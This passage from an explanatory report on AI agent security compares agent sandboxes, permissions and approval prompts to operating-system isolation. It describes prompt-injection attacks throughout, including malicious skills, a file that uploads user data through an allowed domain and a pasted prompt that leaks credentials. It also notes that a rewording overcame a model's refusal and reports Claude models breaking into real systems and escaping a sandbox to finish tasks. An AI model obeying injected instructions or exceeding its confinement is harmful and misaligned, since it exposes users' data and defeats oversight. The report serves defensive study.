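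These results came from tests with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, while the number that worked on IronClaw fell only from 7 to 6. The paper concludes that the choice of model has little effect on many of the attacks, which is true of IronClaw but understates the change in OpenClaw. However, the researchers didn't adapt the OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5, and on IronClaw a simple rewording was enough to overcome a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

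### One context for every tool

An agent is least like an operating system in how it handles memory. If Ana runs several programs in a chain, the kernel keeps their memory separate, and each program receives only what the previous one passes on. An agent's tools all add their results to one context, so text that one tool fetched from a web page can influence the command the model sends to the next tool. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate separation like the kernel's in any of the four agents.

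Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, also compare the context to a process's memory. In one group of their tests, the agent reads credentials to fix a database connection. Later in the same conversation, the user asks for something unrelated, such as a guide for new employees. Because the credentials are still in the context, the agent may copy them into the guide even when there is no attacker.

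Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context that contains only the data it needs, with defined inputs and outputs. CaMeL and FIDES already keep outside text away from the planning model in a similar way. But models are harder to isolate than programs, because a model often needs text from several sources at once, while programs rarely need to read each other's memory. If Ana asks which of two error reports explains the fault, some model has to read both.

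### Confining coding agents

Companies that make coding agents have mostly built their sandboxes from existing operating system features. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. An agent with unlimited network access could send the user's SSH keys to an outside server, and one that can write to any file could escape the sandbox by changing a file that another program later runs.

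Suppose Ana turns on the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the agent runs her website's tests:

1. Claude Code starts the command under Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux, two tools that apply limits through the kernel.
2. The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but not to the rest of her files.
3. Its network connections go through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that compares each domain with an allow-list.
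4. If the command needs a new domain, Claude Code asks Ana or, in some settings, a second model.

The same limits apply to every program the command starts. By default, the command can still read files outside the project, including her SSH keys, but the network limit stops it from sending them to an attacker.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default, doesn't work directly on Windows, and covers only shell commands. The agent's own file tools run outside it, as do *MCP servers*, programs that connect the agent to other services. Ana can isolate these too by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic warns that even then, an agent with network access can leak anything it can read.

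Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its sandbox on by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that commands on the user's computer have no network access and can write only to the current project and temporary folders. Within the project, Codex protects the `.git` folder from changes, because a changed file there could run code later. The cloud version works in a container on OpenAI's servers, in two phases. The first phase installs software and can use the network and any secrets it needs. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts in the second phase, so the agent can't leak them. The agent works offline unless the user allows internet access.

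Agents usually need some network access to do real work. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain how they designed the sandbox in Cursor, a code editor with an agent. On Macs, they rejected Apple's App Sandbox because Cursor would have had to sign every program the agent might run. They also rejected containers, which could run only Linux programs, and virtual machines, which started too slowly and used too much memory. They chose Seatbelt, which Apple had deprecated in 2016. On Linux, they used Landlock and seccomp. In early tests the agent kept repeating blocked commands, so Cursor now tells the model which limit caused the failure.

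A sandbox also reduces interruptions, because the agent needs permission only to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic measured 84% fewer permission prompts in its own use. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often, and that a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox. Prompts and stops aren't directly comparable, and neither figure measures how much harm the sandboxes prevented. Zed, another code editor, now sandboxes its agent's terminal commands by default.

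For people who don't program, Anthropic chose a stronger boundary. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares three approaches:

| Method | Example | What it protects | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system sandbox | Claude Code | Files outside the project, from changes by shell commands | Some tools run outside it |
| Container on a company's server | Code execution in the Claude chatbot | The user's whole computer | The agent can't work directly with local files |
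| Virtual machine on the user's computer | Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | Everything except the folders the user selects | Slower to start, and a company's security software can't monitor what happens inside |

Cowork's agent can still damage the selected folders. Anthropic later moved the part that runs the model out of the virtual machine but kept running commands inside it. The change was meant to let Cowork help the user even if the virtual machine failed to start.

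### Limits that don't depend on the model

Even a working sandbox can let data out through a permitted destination. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers, so its network allow-list included them. Someone showed that a malicious file could exploit this by including instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list.

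Allowing a domain by its address alone had given Cowork ambient authority to upload files to any account there. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain amounts to granting every function available on it. It changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, which ties each request to the right account.

In another test, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Training a model to obey only its user doesn't help here, because the user supplied the instruction, as in a ClickFix attack. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the address would have prevented this.

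Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Because the limit existed only in the instructions, it couldn't block a connection as a correctly configured firewall could have.

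These models had been asked to attack computers, and in one scenario Anthropic describes, Claude played an employee attacking a made-up company. They also ran without the safeguards in released versions, so the incidents don't show how often Ana's agent would attack anyone. But a capable model tests a sandbox harder than an ordinary app does, because it can study an error and try another route, while the torch program tries only what its developer wrote. Anthropic has seen Claude escape from a sandbox just to finish a task.

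### Why separate accounts made little difference

Niu and colleagues tested 406 attacks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with more defences. They planted fake credentials and checked whether these appeared in places such as replies, emails and logs. Other tests checked whether the agent obeyed a malicious skill or document. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

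| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

Niu and colleagues say NemoClaw's main addition to OpenClaw is running the tools under a different user account from the *gateway*, the program that manages the agent. This reduced the average by only 1.8 percentage points.

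Most of the attacks didn't need to cross the boundary between those accounts. If instructions in a document lead the agent to email a database password, the agent has permission both to read the file and to send the email. Similarly, the operating system at Tymshare correctly allowed the compiler to overwrite the bills. To stop such an attack, the runtime would have to check each operation, including which skill or document led to it.

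Containers can still be useful. Pirch and colleagues found that NemoClaw, whose file and network limits they describe as much stricter, blocked five attacks that worked on OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues replaced Google's online services with a simulation on the test machine, so a network filter probably had less to block.

Twenty of the 406 attacks used a malicious *plugin*, code that a skill loads directly into the gateway. These always worked on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with every model, because the code ran without involving the model. All 20 failed on SeClaw because it doesn't load such plugins, but this also means its users can't use any useful plugins that come with skills.

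SeClaw's other defences helped some models much more than others. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate of attacks hidden in documents rose from 58% to 71%. The researchers attribute this to required fields in SeClaw's tools. On OpenClaw the model had often left credentials out of its messages, but on SeClaw it put them in the required fields.

### Skills and declared permissions

Marketplaces offered more than a million agent skills by May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues. Niu and colleagues cite reports of more than 1,184 malicious skills on OpenClaw's official marketplace. None of the three platforms they tested checked publishers' signatures, though a signed skill could still be malicious.

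One test skill includes a script that generates images. When the user asks the agent to run it, the script also collects passwords and access keys and sends them to an attacker. A scanner might find this code, but it is less likely to find a harmful instruction written in ordinary English. The effect of an instruction also depends on the model and the conversation, so a reviewer can't tell from a skill alone which tools the model will use.

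Pirch and colleagues suggest that skills declare permissions, as phone apps do, so that a weather skill, for example, doesn't get access to email. This would help with the programs that come with a skill, if each ran in its own sandbox, but it is harder to apply to the skill's text. When an Android app asks for Ana's location, the kernel identifies the app, but an agent's skills all enter the same context, and the model makes every request. The permission re-delegation problem therefore arises again if the weather skill's text persuades the model to use the email tool, because the runtime can't easily tell which skill caused the request.

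OpenClaw's skills have an `allowed-tools` field that approves the listed tools in advance. Unlike an Android manifest, the field doesn't block anything left off the list.

An agent's purpose also changes with every request, while a weather app's stays much the same. Ana's agent needs to edit code today and may need to read invoices tomorrow. If she gives it permission for everything she might ask, it will have far more access than any one task needs.

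### Approval fatigue

Coding agents at first asked the user before each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Cao and colleagues' study, Android users had approved about 83% of permission requests.

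Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

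The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. But real users' settings also suggest that they find the prompts tiresome. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had created rules to approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users do pay attention to some decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command.

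### Permissions for one task

The system can instead work out permissions from the user's request. ceLLMate does this for websites by selecting policies before the agent reads any untrusted page. Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed something similar for general-purpose agents in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). They point out that whether an agent should delete an email depends on the user's goal and the email's contents, so a fixed permission to delete emails can't be right in every case. In their design, a model uses trusted information to write a policy for the current task that a person can check, and ordinary software then enforces it.

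Claude Code's *auto mode* judges actions one at a time:

1. Actions such as reading files and editing files in the project go ahead without a further check.
2. For most other actions, a model makes a quick decision about whether to block them.
3. If it wants to block one, it considers more carefully whether the user authorised the action.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

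The model making these decisions receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful. Like Chrome's User Alignment Critic, it also doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read.

In Anthropic's first tests, this process wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It often detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" might mean only the branches on their own computer, while the agent tries to delete the shared ones too. A policy derived from a vague request will have the same problem.

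In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. Those commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed many more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported. An important reason was that auto mode didn't check file edits within the project.

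Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code in August 2026. Auto mode is probably safer than prompts that people approve without reading, but it relies on a model's judgement, so it works best inside a sandbox that limits the damage from a wrong decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Agents on phones

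Phones isolate apps from one another, but an agent that works through the screen can cross those boundaries. Suppose Bob sends Ana the name of a restaurant, and she asks her phone's agent to book a taxi there. The agent reads the message, opens the taxi app and taps its buttons. The sandbox still stops the taxi app from reading the chat app's files, but the agent can copy anything it sees in one app into the other.

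An agent from an outside developer might do this through an accessibility service or the developer tool adb. Both routes give the agent far more access than it needs to book a taxi. They also bypass part of Android's multi-party consent, because the chat app's developer never agreed to share messages with the taxi app.

Anything on the screen can also influence the agent, including text from people with no special access to the phone. Guohong Liu and colleagues tested this in *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) by placing misleading content in apps, as an advertiser or another user might. The attacks written by hand misled the agents 28.8% of the time on average. In *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025), Liangxuan Wu and colleagues tested nine mobile agents, including some from phone makers, against 11 types of attack. Every agent was vulnerable to at least one type, and the worst were vulnerable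 to eight. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, but they would still have the same access to the screen.

Apps can instead offer agents *typed functions*, which have a name and a fixed set of inputs. Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions let developers do this. The taxi app could offer a function called `book_ride` that takes a pick-up point and a destination:

| | Reading and tapping the screen | Calling a typed function |
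|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Everything visible, including adverts and messages | The function's result |
| What it can do | Almost anything the user could do by tapping | Only what the developer offers |
| Developer's consent | Not needed | Given by offering the function |
| Which apps it works with | Most existing apps | Only apps whose developers have added functions |

Typed functions don't prevent prompt injection. A function that returns a message also returns any instruction in it, and the agent could send the user's private information through a function for writing messages. But the phone can require a permission or a confirmation for a function such as `book_ride`, because the function performs a known action. It can't reliably do that for a tap at a screen position.
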